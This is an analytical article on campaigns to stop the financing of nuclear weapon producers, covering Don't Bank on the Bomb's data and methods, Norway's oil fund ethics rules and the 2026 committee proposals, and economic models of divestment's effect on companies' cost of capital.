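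The two Chinese manufacturers have no publicly traded shares that a foreign fund could sell, and they can borrow from Chinese banks. China Construction Bank alone had provided about $950 million. In South Korea, the largest investors included the National Pension Service and Hanwha's own affiliates, which are unlikely to respond to a campaign run from Utrecht. KDI's shares belong to its employees and a company they set up.

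Foreign funds can still sell their shares in Poongsan. *M&A Winds Sweep the Defense Industry* (Yang, 2026) reported in March that the company was moving to sell its defence division, but the reason was a problem with management succession. In July the chairman, Ryu Jin, ruled out a sale, according to Akrostec (2026). He also announced plans to spend the division's profits on a golf course and a hotel, so Poongsan's ammunition business does not seem to be short of capital.

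## The campaign against financing nuclear weapon producers

Nuclear weapon producers have plenty of orders, unlike most of the companies that gave up cluster munitions, which had few left. The nine nuclear-armed states spent more than $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024, according to Muñoz and Snyder, and all nine are modernising or expanding them. Through their campaign Don't Bank on the Bomb, PAX and ICAN have tried for more than a decade to persuade banks and investors to stop financing these producers. The campaign centres on a regular report that names the financiers.

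### How the campaign works

The researchers start with a list of producers that includes only companies with private investors or lenders. *At Great Cost* (Muñoz, Snyder and Oudes, 2025) moved the Russian state company Rostec to the watchlist because the researchers had found no private finance for it.

Profundo, a Dutch research firm, then searches commercial databases, company accounts and pension funds' published portfolios for the money. An institution has a significant tie to the industry if it meets either of these conditions:

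- it owns at least 0.5 percent of the shares or bonds of at least one producer;
- it has recently taken part in a loan to a producer, or underwritten a producer's shares or bonds.

The 2026 edition counts finance as recent if it was provided since 1 January 2023, and also includes older loans that were still running on 1 October 2024. Most of the shareholding figures are from 30 June 2025. Profundo adds a subsidiary's finance to its parent's and counts investments that an institution manages for clients as well as those it owns. It excludes finance from governments.

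Because the companies differ so much in size, the 0.5 percent threshold includes some small investments and excludes much larger ones. Subhkam Ventures, an Indian investor, is listed for a $2 million stake in the engineering firm Walchandnagar Industries. An investor with 0.4 percent of RTX would not be listed, though its stake would be worth roughly $400 million or more.

Before publication, PAX tries to contact every institution to check its figures. The 2013 edition had a "Hall of Shame" of 298 institutions, a "Hall of Fame" and 20 runners-up with weaker policies, according to Statewatch's *Don’t Bank on the Bomb*. Pressenza reports that ICAN has advised supporters to meet bank representatives, protest outside branches and promote boycotts. Kapasi's *Don’t Bank on the Bomb! UK* gives British campaigners a list of targets and a guide to writing an exclusion policy.

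### The results since 2021

In April 2026 Muñoz and Snyder reported that 301 institutions in 23 countries had significant ties to the 25 producers. The institutions held $709 billion in shares and bonds and had provided just under $300 billion in loans and underwriting. The number of institutions had fallen in each of the previous three editions of the report.

| Year of figures | Institutions | Shares and bonds | Loans | Underwriting |
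|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 338 | $354 billion | $211 billion | $120 billion |
| 2022 | 306 | $461 billion | $180 billion | $105 billion |
| 2023 | 287 | $477 billion | $222 billion | $55 billion |
| 2024 | 260 | $514 billion | $205 billion | $65 billion |
| 2025 | 301 | $709 billion | $208 billion | $92 billion |

Sources give two different figures for the number of investors in 2024. PAX's *Don't Bank on the Bomb 2026* (2026), a web page announcing the new edition, gives 206, but both the previous edition and the new one give 260. The launch email that Thomas (2026) forwarded to a mailing list, *New Don't Bank on the Bomb shows an increased number of investors*, reports 41 more investors, and Free Malaysia Today's *Investments in nuclear weapons production surge* (2026) reports a rise of 15 percent. Both are consistent with 260. Somebody at PAX probably swapped two digits, which made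 a rise of about 16 percent look like one of 46 percent.

The ten largest investors hold two-thirds of the shares and bonds, and American institutions hold 87 percent. Vanguard, with $108 billion, and CalSTRS, the Californian teachers' pension fund, with $5 million, each count as one institution. Dozens of small investors could divest without changing the total much. Something like this may have happened between 2021 and 2024, when the number of institutions fell by 23 percent while the value of shares and bonds rose by 45 percent.

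### How much of the increase came from share prices

The campaign's tables can show an increase for a fund that is divesting if share prices rise. Suppose a fund owns a million shares in a weapons company, and the price rises from $100 to $140 over a year. The fund's holding grows from $100 million to $140 million, although it has bought nothing and the company has received nothing. If the fund had sold a fifth of its shares during the year, the remaining 800,000 would still be worth $112 million, and the tables would show an increase of 12 percent.

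Muñoz and Snyder mention that defence shares surged in 2025, but they do not say how much of the $195 billion growth in holdings came from higher share prices and how much from purchases. Their share price figures cover only February 2022 to March 2024. However, their tables allow a rough estimate of the effect of prices. Index funds hold companies roughly in proportion to market value, so the value of their holdings moves mostly with share prices. Vanguard, State Street and Geode mainly run index funds, and the value of their combined shareholdings in the producers rose by a third, from $149.6 billion to $199.4 billion.

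If rising share prices increased everyone's holdings by a third, they added about $169 billion to the $508 billion of shares reported in the previous edition. State Street's holdings grew the least of the three, by 27 percent, and that rate gives $135 billion. Share prices therefore probably explain between 70 and 90 percent of the increase. This estimate may be a little high, because savers also put new money into index funds and the 2026 figures include companies missing from the earlier ones.

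Some investors do seem to have bought a lot of shares. The holdings of Children's Investment Fund Management, a British hedge fund manager, rose from $4.3 billion to $16.3 billion, far more than prices could explain. BlackRock's shareholdings grew by 64 percent, which is also hard to explain by prices, since BlackRock runs large index funds too. BlackRock may have bought more shares, or Profundo's new data may include more of the shares it already held. Buying existing shares gives the producers no new money.

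### Other reasons the figures move

The number of institutions rose from 260 to 301, and changes in the research may explain part of the rise. For the 2025 edition, Profundo used Refinitiv Eikon, Refinitiv EMAXX, Bloomberg and IJGlobal. For 2026, it kept only IJGlobal and added FactSet, Dealogic and PitchBook. A database that covers more small investors will produce a longer list even if no investor has bought anything. Share prices cannot explain the rise, because the threshold is a percentage of each company, and a price change does not move an investor across it if the investor keeps the same number of shares.

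Several of the investors added to the list in 2026 had been on it before. Among names beginning with A to D alone, eight shareholders and bondholders appear in the 2024 edition, disappear in 2025 and return in 2026, including Aviva, Barclays and CalSTRS. Barclays was listed with $1.5 billion in 2024 and $1.2 billion in 2026. The 2026 sum is all in one company, so Barclays may have fallen just below the 0.5 percent threshold for a year. The change of databases could also explain the gap. Neither explanation would imply that Barclays had changed its position on nuclear weapons.

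The list of companies also changed in 2026, when Amentum and BWX Technologies were added and Jacobs was removed. BWX Technologies had been on the watchlist only because its financial data was not available in time. The two additions account for $17 billion of the shares and bonds. They matter more for bank finance, where they account for $15.6 billion and the total rose by $29.8 billion. Removing Jacobs offsets some of this, but a good part of the apparent growth in bank finance still comes from counting different companies.

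The totals also contain some double counting. When a bank underwrites a bond and a fund buys it, the bond appears under both underwriting and holdings, so adding the $709 billion to the $300 billion would count some bonds twice. If a company replaces one credit line with another during the period, both can count. The periods covered by successive editions overlap, so a loan made in early 2023 belongs in three of them. Institutions can also appear twice. The 2026 edition lists FIAM Holdings, part of the Fidelity group, separately from Fidelity Investments, although the method is supposed to combine them.

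Errors in the data on this financing have been as large as the trends. Muñoz, Snyder and Oudes (2024) corrected the February 2024 edition of *Untenable investments* three months later because Profundo's data had overstated loans by $41.9 billion and underwriting by $24.6 billion. With the error, bank finance seemed to have grown by about $57 billion since the previous edition, when it had actually fallen by $9.4 billion. PAX published the correction openly, but readers have reason to be wary of any yearly change of that size.

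The reports are still useful for finding out which institutions finance which producer. A customer can look up whether her bank lends to Northrop Grumman, for example. The yearly totals are much less useful for judging whether the campaign is working.

### Investors that changed their rules

Exclusion policies are better evidence of the campaign's influence, because institutions adopt them deliberately. PAX and ICAN have profiled 109 institutions with public, group-wide policies on nuclear weapons, according to Altiorem's *Moving away from mass destruction*, a summary of their study. The Dutch pension fund ABP announced in January 2018 that it would sell its shares in nuclear weapon producers. The campaigners told Free Malaysia Today that institutions that explicitly avoid such companies managed more than $4 trillion by the end of 2025.

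Recently several European institutions have gone the other way. Muñoz and Snyder name seven:

- Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, which had never excluded the industry completely, opened its funds to more of the producers in 2024.
- The German insurer Allianz already invested heavily in producers. In March 2025 it said it would also allow them in its ESG funds.
- The Swedish bank SEB now accepts nuclear weapon companies with headquarters in NATO countries.
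- The Danish pension fund PFA had excluded all producers. In May 2025, citing global tensions, it gave itself room to invest in Airbus, Thales, BAE Systems and Boeing.
- The Swedish insurer Länsförsäkringar also loosened a comprehensive exclusion.
- The Belgian banks Belfius and KBC have reportedly relaxed their restrictions.

Norway is considering looser rules for its oil fund, and the European Commission has clarified that its definition of prohibited weapons does not cover nuclear weapons.

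Only Danske, Allianz and SEB are among the 301 institutions in the 2026 edition. The other four are presumably too small to own 0.5 percent of a producer, and they do not lend to one. Their decisions to exclude nuclear weapons, and later to drop the exclusion, would therefore not have changed the campaign's headline number. Danske is the clearest case where policy and data agree. The 2025 edition listed no shares or bonds for it, and the 2026 edition listed $846 million.

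### Whether the treaty caused the earlier fall

In early 2025 the campaign attributed the shrinking list of institutions to the nuclear ban treaty. Salisbury CND's *At Great Cost* (2025), a post by a local British disarmament group, presents the 23 percent drop since the treaty took effect as proof that the ban was making institutions reconsider. Samuel, in *Nuclear Risk*, goes further, describing an "exodus of capital". He dates the fall from 287 institutions to 260 to the period since the treaty entered into force, but that was the change between two editions of the list. There was also no net loss of capital, since the value of the holdings rose in each of those years.

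The treaty may well have influenced some institutions. By early 2025, 131 investors had publicly supported it and asked governments to extend its obligations to private companies, according to Muñoz and colleagues. ABP made its announcement six months after governments adopted the treaty. A pension fund that excludes Boeing can defend the decision to its members more easily by pointing to a UN treaty.

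But the fall in the count is poor evidence for this. Almost none of the financiers are in states that have joined the treaty (only three in the 2026 edition, all South African), so there are too few to test whether institutions in member states left faster than others. For the 2024 edition, PAX also dropped a manual search of selected institutions that it had carried out for earlier ones, which may have removed some of the 19 that disappeared that year. Underwriting also fell by almost half between 2021 and 2024. A bank that took part in one bond sale drops off the list a few years later unless it takes part in another, regardless of its position on the treaty.

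The rise in 2025 is a further problem, because the treaty was still in force and had gained members. The campaigners blame pressure from governments and arms companies, which is plausible. The treaty may have pushed the number down for some years before rearmament pushed it up, but in that case the count cannot show how strong either influence was. The count has hardly changed overall, from 298 institutions in 2013 to 301 now, although differences in method make the two figures only roughly comparable.

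### States as customers

A more basic objection to the campaign is that nuclear weapon producers may not need investors much. Their customers are governments, which pay for the weapons out of taxes whether or not a pension fund objects. Hartung and Semler calculate in *Profits of War* that the Pentagon awarded $771 billion in contracts to Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman between 2020 and 2024, or about $154 billion a year. All five are on the campaign's list. In the 33 months that the latest edition mainly covers, banks provided the same companies with about $144 billion in loans and underwriting, or $52 billion a year. Half of this financing went to Boeing, whose airliner business was in trouble. The contracts also cover conventional weapons, but they suggest that these companies depend more on the government than on banks.

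Governments also bear much of the financial risk. For new weapons, they often reimburse the contractor's costs and add a fee, so the company does not have to risk its own money on a missile that may not work. The American government owns plants that make warheads and pays companies to run them. BWX Technologies took over the management of Pantex, the main warhead assembly plant, without having had to raise the money to build it. An operator like this needs staff and a good record more than capital.

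The same five large contractors paid shareholders more cash than they generated from 2017 to 2024, according to Semler's analysis of their accounts in *Arms companies pay shareholders more cash than they generate*. If lenders became scarce, such a company could cut its dividends and share buybacks long before it had to cut a missile programme. Managers might dislike the loss to shareholders, but the company would still deliver its weapons.

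If private owners withdrew, a government could take their place. The French state already owns 62 percent of Naval Group, which builds France's nuclear-armed submarines, and more than a quarter of Thales. In Russia the state owns or controls the known producers, so a campaign aimed at private banks has no leverage over them. In the worst case for the campaign, successful divestment would weaken only the arsenals of countries with private arms companies. There is no sign that divestment has come close to having this effect.

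Supporters of deterrence add that these governments are acting lawfully. No nuclear-armed state has joined the ban treaty, and the older Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them as nuclear powers. Several financial institutions cite that treaty to justify investing in companies that supply NATO arsenals. On this view, a bank that refuses to finance a submarine ordered by an elected government is putting its own judgement in place of the voters'.

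Campaigners answer the point about money by saying that companies have to borrow or issue bonds to win contracts. Muñoz and colleagues call private funding "crucial" in the 2024 edition. They give no example of a nuclear weapons programme that was delayed or stopped by a lack of private finance, and the claim is doubtful for a company like General Dynamics, which had only $6.8 billion in loans and underwriting in the latest edition, against outstanding nuclear contracts potentially worth at least $28 billion. The claim is more convincing for companies with heavy debts. Peraton, a private American contractor, had $8.9 billion in loans and underwriting, and Amentum had $13.8 billion. Such companies could be in real difficulty if enough banks refused to renew their loans, but their lenders are mostly large American banks, which have shown little interest in refusing.

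On lawfulness, Muñoz and Snyder rely on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, non-binding standards under which companies are responsible for respecting human rights even where their governments fail to. They argue that a weapon that kills indiscriminately threatens human rights, so an investor has to do more than check that the contract is legal. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks legality is enough. It will not persuade someone who believes that deterrence prevents wars and so protects more people than it endangers, and most of the disagreement is about whether that belief is true.

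Some investors say that the war in Ukraine has changed things. The campaigners reply that the weapons are as indiscriminate as before and that a higher risk of nuclear war calls for stricter rules. They also point out that investors in French missiles can't easily cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty in their defence. Its members have promised to pursue disarmament, but in March 2026 President Macron announced that France would build more warheads, its first increase since 1992. On the cost to investors, the campaigners cite the $4 trillion held by institutions that exclude producers. That figure shows that a large institution can do without investing in these companies, but the surge in the companies' share prices suggests that, for now, they don't need those institutions' money.

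Companies do at least notice investors' questions. In 2025, Jacobs published a statement on its "exposure" to defence and nuclear work, saying it no longer provided services to the Nevada test site and was not seeking to. However, Amentum now does that work, with financing from banks.

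## Norway's oil fund and its Council on Ethics

Norway's oil fund invests the state's oil and gas income abroad. It is worth about $2.3 trillion and owns roughly 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies, according to Income Magazine's *Fondul suveran al Norvegiei, de 2.300 de miliarde de dolari, ar putea*. For twenty years it excluded weapons producers and published its reasons. In November 2025 Norway suspended new exclusions, and a government committee has since proposed letting the fund buy shares in most of the nuclear weapon producers it had excluded.

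### Products and conduct

The government adopted ethical guidelines for the fund in November 2004, two years after the legal opinion on its shares in a landmine manufacturer. According to the Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), Parliament has since confirmed that the fund has two equally important ethical aims. The fund should earn returns for present and future generations and avoid investing in companies that cause or contribute to serious ethical violations.

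Some of the criteria for excluding companies concern their products. The Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) lists weapons that "in normal use, violate fundamental humanitarian principles". It names nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, cluster munitions, anti-personnel mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and weapons that wound with undetectable fragments. A 2020 review also proposed lethal autonomous weapons, but they are not on the list. The criteria also exclude producers of tobacco and recreational cannabis, and mining and power companies above certain limits for coal.

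Other criteria concern conduct, such as serious human rights violations, severe environmental damage, gross corruption, and selling weapons to states that use them unlawfully. Bulldozers are not a prohibited product, so the fund could exclude the American manufacturer Caterpillar only because of what a customer did with them. The fund can exclude a company under these criteria if there is an unacceptable risk that it contributes to or is responsible for violations. The decision therefore depends on how likely the conduct is to continue, as well as on what the company has already done.

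According to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, the guidelines required the fund to exclude every producer of the listed weapons, but let it choose whether to exclude companies for their conduct. The Council thinks the product exclusions followed "almost automatically" from the political directions.

For nuclear weapons, the Council had to decide which of a weapon's hundreds of parts were key, and it hired an expert in 2017 to help. It did not consider building a submarine for nuclear missiles sufficient grounds for exclusion until 2021, when the government changed the guidelines to cover such delivery systems. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Norway's Ethical Recommendations* had predicted that this change could lead to the exclusion of General Dynamics or Rolls-Royce. Of the two, the fund has excluded only General Dynamics.

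Conduct cases leave more room for disagreement, because someone else often commits the violation. The 2020 review committee said a company can "contribute" without being legally complicit. The Council therefore considers how much the violation depends on the company's goods, whether the company adapted them for the conflict, and whether it supplies them regularly. Using these criteria, two careful people could easily disagree about a bulldozer manufacturer, but they would be much less likely to disagree about a company that makes cluster bombs.

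### From the Council's research to a published decision

The Council on Ethics has five members and its own staff. The finance ministry appoints the members and sets the budget, but the Council chooses its own cases. The ministry itself decided on exclusions until the end of 2014. Since then the decisions have belonged to Norges Bank, the central bank, which manages the fund. Until November 2025 a case went through these steps:

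1. The Council searched the fund's portfolio for possible violations, using data services, news reports and the work of campaign groups. It sometimes hired consultants to investigate factories or plantations.
2. It contacted the company and asked for information. In conduct cases, a company facing exclusion or observation also received a draft of the recommendation to comment on.
3. It recommended to Norges Bank that the fund exclude the company or put it under observation, usually for four years.
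4. Norges Bank decided. It could follow the recommendation, choose the milder measure, or keep the shares and try to change the company's behaviour through engagement, which means talking to managers and voting at shareholder meetings.
5. Norges Bank published its decision, and the Council published its recommendation with the reasons.
6. The Council checked every year whether the reasons for each exclusion still applied, and if they didn't, it recommended readmitting the company.

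This arrangement separated ethical judgement from managing the money. Norges Bank could reject the Council's advice, but had to do so publicly. Between 2015 and 2025, the bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's recommendation. In seven cases it chose observation although the Council had recommended exclusion, and in ten it chose engagement, which the Council was not allowed to recommend. At the end of 2025, another 65 companies were on the exclusion list because of coal, but Norges Bank handled those without the Council.

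The Council assessed more than 1,000 cases over the period, and few ended in exclusion. It was in touch with about 60 companies a year. Nearly a quarter of the decisions to exclude companies or place them under observation involved businesses tied to the conflicts in Myanmar, the West Bank, Sudan and Ukraine.

### The weapons exclusions

In a submission to the committee reviewing the rules, ICAN (2026) lists the 14 companies that the fund excludes for nuclear weapons.

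| Published | Company | Work that led to exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| January 2006 | Boeing | Guidance and silo communications for Minuteman III |
| January 2006 | Honeywell | Nuclear testing, later tritium production |
| January 2006 | Northrop Grumman | Building and maintaining nuclear weapon systems |
| January 2006 | Safran | M51 missile |
| 2006 | Airbus | ASMPA and M51 missiles |
| January 2013 | BWX Technologies | Highly enriched uranium |
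| January 2013 | Jacobs | Share in the company running Britain's warhead factory |
| August 2013 | Lockheed Martin | Minuteman III re-entry systems, Trident missiles |
| January 2018 | BAE Systems | Maintaining Trident and Minuteman III |
| January 2018 | Fluor | Tritium production |
| January 2018 | Huntington Ingalls | Tritium production |
| May 2024 | L3Harris | Rocket engines for nuclear missiles |
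| September 2024 | General Dynamics | American nuclear-armed submarines |
| September 2024 | Larsen & Toubro | Indian nuclear-armed submarines |

ICAN counts another two companies excluded for cluster munitions but does not name them. The fund excluded the whole L3Harris group because L3Harris had bought Aerojet Rocketdyne, an engine maker the fund had excluded in 2007 under its earlier name, GenCorp.

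Norges Bank lifted 20 exclusions of all kinds between 2015 and 2025. The clearest case involving weapons was Singapore Technologies Engineering. Readmitted companies can be excluded again, as BAE was after less than five years.

ForUM (2025), a Norwegian network of campaign groups, said the fund was not adequately complying with its own weapons rule because it was still invested in seven companies linked to nuclear weapons or the platforms that launch them.

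### Whether other investors copied the fund

KLP, the Norwegian pension company, writes that its weapons criterion corresponds to the fund's. It also relied on the Council's annual report when deciding what counts as a key component. This is good evidence that another investor shares both the rule and the Council's reasoning, though as a Norwegian company it might have chosen similar rules anyway.

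Claims about the Council's and the fund's influence on others are hard to check. In *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, Tollersrud (2026) calls the Council a kind of gold standard that many countries have copied. *Förslaget*, a Dagens PS article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that many investors also followed the fund in excluding tobacco, nuclear weapons and later coal. Neither article counts these investors or explains how many would have excluded the same companies without Norway's example.

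Danske Bank, Allianz and PFA all loosened their rules before Norway suspended exclusions. The fund's published reasons probably made it easier for smaller investors to exclude a company, because they could use the Council's research without paying for their own. Large investors with their own analysts needed that research less.

### Caterpillar, the Israeli banks and the suspension

In August 2025, during an election campaign, the newspaper Aftenposten reported that the fund had invested in a company that maintained Israeli fighter jets used in Gaza. The Socialist Left Party then said it would not negotiate a budget with the governing Labour Party until the fund sold its shares in several companies. On 25 August the fund announced that it was pulling out of Caterpillar and five Israeli banks, according to Wergeland and Lydersen (2026), in *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*.

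The Council had warned of an unacceptable risk that the companies were contributing to serious human rights violations. In Caterpillar's case, Israel had used the company's bulldozers to demolish Palestinian homes. The American government objected immediately, and the State Department said it was very concerned.

Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, was more worried that the same reasoning could next force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because of their work for Israel. The fund is supposed to own a broad share of the world's companies, and leaving out a few of the largest would move it much further from its index than leaving out Caterpillar.

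On 4 November 2025 parliament asked the government to review the ethical rules. The Labour government had the support of right-wing parties for this. Three days later the government appointed a committee, led by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, and issued interim guidelines. They kept the criteria for weapons and conduct but changed what follows when a company meets them:

- The Council tells Norges Bank about the company but may not recommend exclusion or observation.
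- The Council does not publish these assessments.
- Norges Bank may not exclude a company or put it under observation. It can talk to the company, vote its shares, or sell them if its ordinary investment mandate allows.
- Existing exclusions remain, and the Council can still recommend lifting them. It publishes those recommendations.

Under these rules, companies can be removed from the exclusion list but not added to it. The dispute that led to the suspension was about Caterpillar's conduct and did not involve cluster munitions, but the fund can no longer formally exclude a company that starts making them. Norges Bank could still sell the shares, but the public would not hear the Council's reasons.

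Council member Cecilie Hellestveit resigned over the change. In March 2026 a UN working group on business and human rights criticised Norway for giving up the option to divest over violations of international norms. The group found this incompatible with the UN Guiding Principles, according to *Etisk forvaltning av oljefondet* (2026), a report from LO, Norway's trade union confederation. Politicians on the left complained that the fund's Israeli shares had grown twice as fast as the rest of the fund in the first half of 2026. Wergeland and Lydersen attribute the growth to rising share prices and note that the fund owned fewer Israeli companies than a year earlier.

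### What the Gjedrem committee proposed

The committee delivered its report, *Responsible Financial Management* (NOU 2026: 11), on 15 October 2026. Its recommendations were unanimous, according to UA.News' *Norwegian committee urges fund to invest in nuclear weapons makers*.

The fund would still exclude nuclear weapon producers in general, but with an exception for some countries. According to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an article from a business school where one of the committee's members teaches, a company would qualify if its home country met both of these conditions:

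- it is a nuclear-weapon state that belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty;
- it is an ally of Norway.

Only the United States, Britain and France meet both conditions. Russia and China are recognised nuclear powers but not allies, and India has not joined the treaty. Of the 14 excluded companies, the ten American ones, Britain's BAE and France's Safran would qualify, but India's Larsen & Toubro would not.

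It is less certain that Airbus could return, because the fund lists it as a Dutch company and the Netherlands has no nuclear weapons of its own. If "based in" refers to the country of registration, Airbus would stay out, while Safran, its partner in building the M51 missile, could return. Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, instead describes the exception as covering companies that make nuclear weapons for the three allied powers. Airbus would qualify under that wording, and the press has generally assumed that it would.

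Observator News' *Fondul suveran al Norvegiei, cel mai mare din lume, ar putea începe* reports that the committee kept the bans on cluster munitions, landmines, and biological and chemical weapons. But it would drop the 2021 criterion on selling weapons to states that use them unlawfully, according to Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*. A company that sells ordinary bombs to a government that drops them on civilians would then be harder to exclude than it was before the suspension.

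The Council would continue to assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them. Norges Bank would decide that, normally trying engagement first and excluding a company only if engagement failed. This would make permanent much of what the interim guidelines introduced, but Norges Bank would regain the power to exclude companies.

The committee wants Norges Bank to keep publishing the names of excluded companies and the reasons for excluding them. But the Council's advice to the Bank would be confidential, according to Tollersrud. If the Council found a serious risk and the Bank kept the shares, the public might never learn of it. Under the old system, anyone could compare the Council's recommendation with the Bank's decision.

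Financial considerations could also outweigh ethical ones in some cases. This matters most for the fund's largest holdings, where an exclusion costs the most. The committee discussed the growing weight of the biggest American technology companies and cited a Norges Bank study of how excluding Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would have affected the fund. Under such a rule, the fund might exclude a small company but keep a very large one that did the same thing. That is hard to defend on ethical grounds, though it may be the only way to apply conduct rules to a fund meant to track the whole market.

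### The reasons for the change

Norway belongs to NATO, which relies on the nuclear weapons of three of its members. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that Stoltenberg calls it "a paradox" that the fund is not allowed to own the companies that make this deterrent credible. His appeal to consistency has some force, because a government that thinks it needs allied nuclear weapons can't easily say that making them violates fundamental humanitarian principles. But the contradiction is not new, since Norway was already in NATO when it wrote the guidelines. The government is now more worried about war than it was then.

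Norway also buys weapons from companies its oil fund excludes. It has ordered frigates from BAE, for example. ICAN replies that a buyer pays for a particular product, while a shareholder profits from everything the company does. The distinction is reasonable, but BAE receives money from the frigate contract and would receive none if the fund bought existing shares.

The fear of retaliation comes from the fund's concentration in the United States, where it holds more than half of its investments, according to Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*. The fund also pays for about a quarter of Norway's state budget each year, so American measures against it would soon affect public services. In its March 2026 white paper, *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (Regjeringen.no), the government warned that other countries might see the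 fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy and react. The committee agreed, and wants Norway to deal with the conduct of other states through diplomacy instead of the fund.

This third reason supports the change to the Council's role better than the nuclear exception. The American protests in 2025 were about Caterpillar and Israel, and by then the fund had excluded Boeing and Northrop Grumman for almost twenty years. Readmitting them may please Washington, but it would not help prevent another dispute over a company's conduct.

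### The objections

The Norwegian Red Cross called investment in nuclear weapon producers a serious ethical departure and warned that it could help make the weapons seem normal. Amnesty International's Norwegian branch thinks the proposals would make companies less accountable.

In September, before the committee reported, ICAN argued that a nuclear weapon kills just as indiscriminately when an ally owns it. This argument applies directly to the proposed exception, because the existing rule is based on what a weapon does in normal use, and an American warhead does the same as a Russian one. The committee based its reasoning on whom a weapon deters and protects, which is a different principle from the one behind the bans on mines and cluster munitions. Someone who accepts that principle for nuclear weapons would need a further reason to reject it for cluster munitions, which some allies also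 keep.

ICAN also pointed out that the arms industry has made record profits and has not lacked capital. This is a good answer to the argument that Norway's deterrent depends on the fund buying shares, but it is hard to reconcile with the campaigners' own claim that private funding is crucial to the producers.

The Council's chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, objected mainly to the change in the Council's role. On 28 October he accused the committee of proposing "a dramatic weakening" of the fund's ethical compass and said he would resign if the government's final decision followed the proposals, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026). He believes the open procedure made decisions consistent and kept politics out of them.

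He is probably right about ordinary cases. Norges Bank could cite a published recommendation when a government or a company complained, and publication made it hard to do either of them a quiet favour. Martin Sandbu, a Financial Times commentator, similarly expects a weaker Council to invite more political pressure on Norway. But the open procedure did not keep politics out in 2025. Parties campaigned for particular exclusions, the fund announced several of them two weeks before the election, and the government then suspended the system because of exclusions that the Council had not yet recommended.

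### What remains to be decided in 2027

The proposals are open to public consultation until 15 January 2027. Norges Bank is due to give its view that month, the finance ministry plans to present new rules in the spring, and parliament is expected to vote in the middle of the year. Until then the interim guidelines apply and the 14 nuclear exclusions stand.

The vote could be awkward for the government because Labour has no majority and needs the Socialist Left and the Greens to pass its budget. Both parties oppose investing in nuclear weapon producers, as do many people in Labour. The Liberals called the idea "enormously problematic". The Progress Party supports it, while the Conservatives have said only that the report is a good starting point. Labour could try to pass the rules with the right, as it did with the suspension, but it would then have to negotiate its next budget with the parties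 it had outvoted.

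## What exclusion did to companies' share prices and conduct

The Norwegian debate is mostly about which companies the oil fund ought to own, but economists have also used the fund's published decisions to study whether exclusion affects the companies. Exclusion seems to have moved their share prices only briefly. Research on coal suggests that companies suffer more when banks stop lending to them.

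### Why a sale to a willing buyer changes little

A fund that sells its shares takes no money out of the company. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) argues that the sale can affect the company in only two ways. The new owners may vote differently from the old one, or the share price may fall and stay down, which raises the company's cost of capital. Investors willing to buy the shares are unlikely to press the company to give up a weapon. A lower price also attracts investors who don't object to the weapon, and they keep buying until most of the discount has gone.

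Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001) explain in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* why some of the discount should remain. Investors dislike risk, so they spread their money over many companies. If "green" investors refuse to own polluting companies, the others have to put more of their money into those companies, and they accept the added risk only at a lower price. The lower share price raises a polluting company's cost of capital, so the company has reason to reform if cleaning up would cost less than that increase. The same reasoning applies to a company that could stop making a weapon.

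### How large the effect should be

Berk and van Binsbergen calculate the size of the effect from the share of money that excludes, the size of the excluded group and how closely its returns follow the rest of the market. If the excluded shares are about as volatile as the market, the standard model behind such calculations gives:

Δ = π × d × γ / (1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

- Δ is the rise in the excluded companies' cost of capital.
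- π is the market premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over a riskless investment.
- d is the excluded companies' share of the stock market's total value.
- γ is the share of all investors' money that excludes them.
- ρ is the correlation between the excluded companies' returns and those of the rest of the market. It is 1 if the two always move together and 0 if they are unrelated.

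The product d × γ / (1 − γ) is the extra amount that the remaining investors must hold. If the excluded companies are 1 percent of the market and investors with half of all the money refuse to hold them, the other investors must put 2 percent of their money into them instead of 1 percent. The term 1 − ρ² is the part of these companies' risk that the remaining investors cannot offset by holding less of other shares. When ρ is close to 1, the excluded shares are nearly interchangeable with the others, so investors need very little extra return to swap other shares for them.

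Berk and van Binsbergen put socially conscious money at less than 2 percent of American stock market wealth and the excluded companies at about a quarter of all companies. Using a 2 percent share, a market premium of 6 percent and a correlation of 0.925, they estimate that exclusion raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). In a Stanford Graduate School of Business interview, *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk says the effect is still only 8 basis points with the much higher count of ethical money from a trade group that promotes such investing. He and van Binsbergen think excluders would need more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect.

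Weapons producers are a much smaller group. Suppose they make up 1 percent of the market's value and their returns have a correlation of only 0.7 with those of the rest of the market, because military orders do not follow the business cycle. The market premium is again 6 percent. The table shows what happens to a share that pays $5 a year and costs $62.50 when investors require a return of 8 percent.

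| Money that excludes the producers | Producers' share of the remaining investors' money | Rise in cost of capital | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02% | 0.06 basis points | $62.50 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.3 basis points | $62.47 |
| 50% | 2% | 3 basis points | $62.26 |
| 80% | 5% | 12 basis points | $61.56 |
| 90% | 10% | 28 basis points | $60.42 |
| 95% | 20% | 58 basis points | $58.27 |

Investors holding about 94 percent of all money would have to exclude the producers' shares to raise the companies' cost of capital by half a percentage point. If the shares were one and a half times as volatile as the market, the effects of exclusion would be a little more than twice as large, but still very small for any realistic number of investors taking part.

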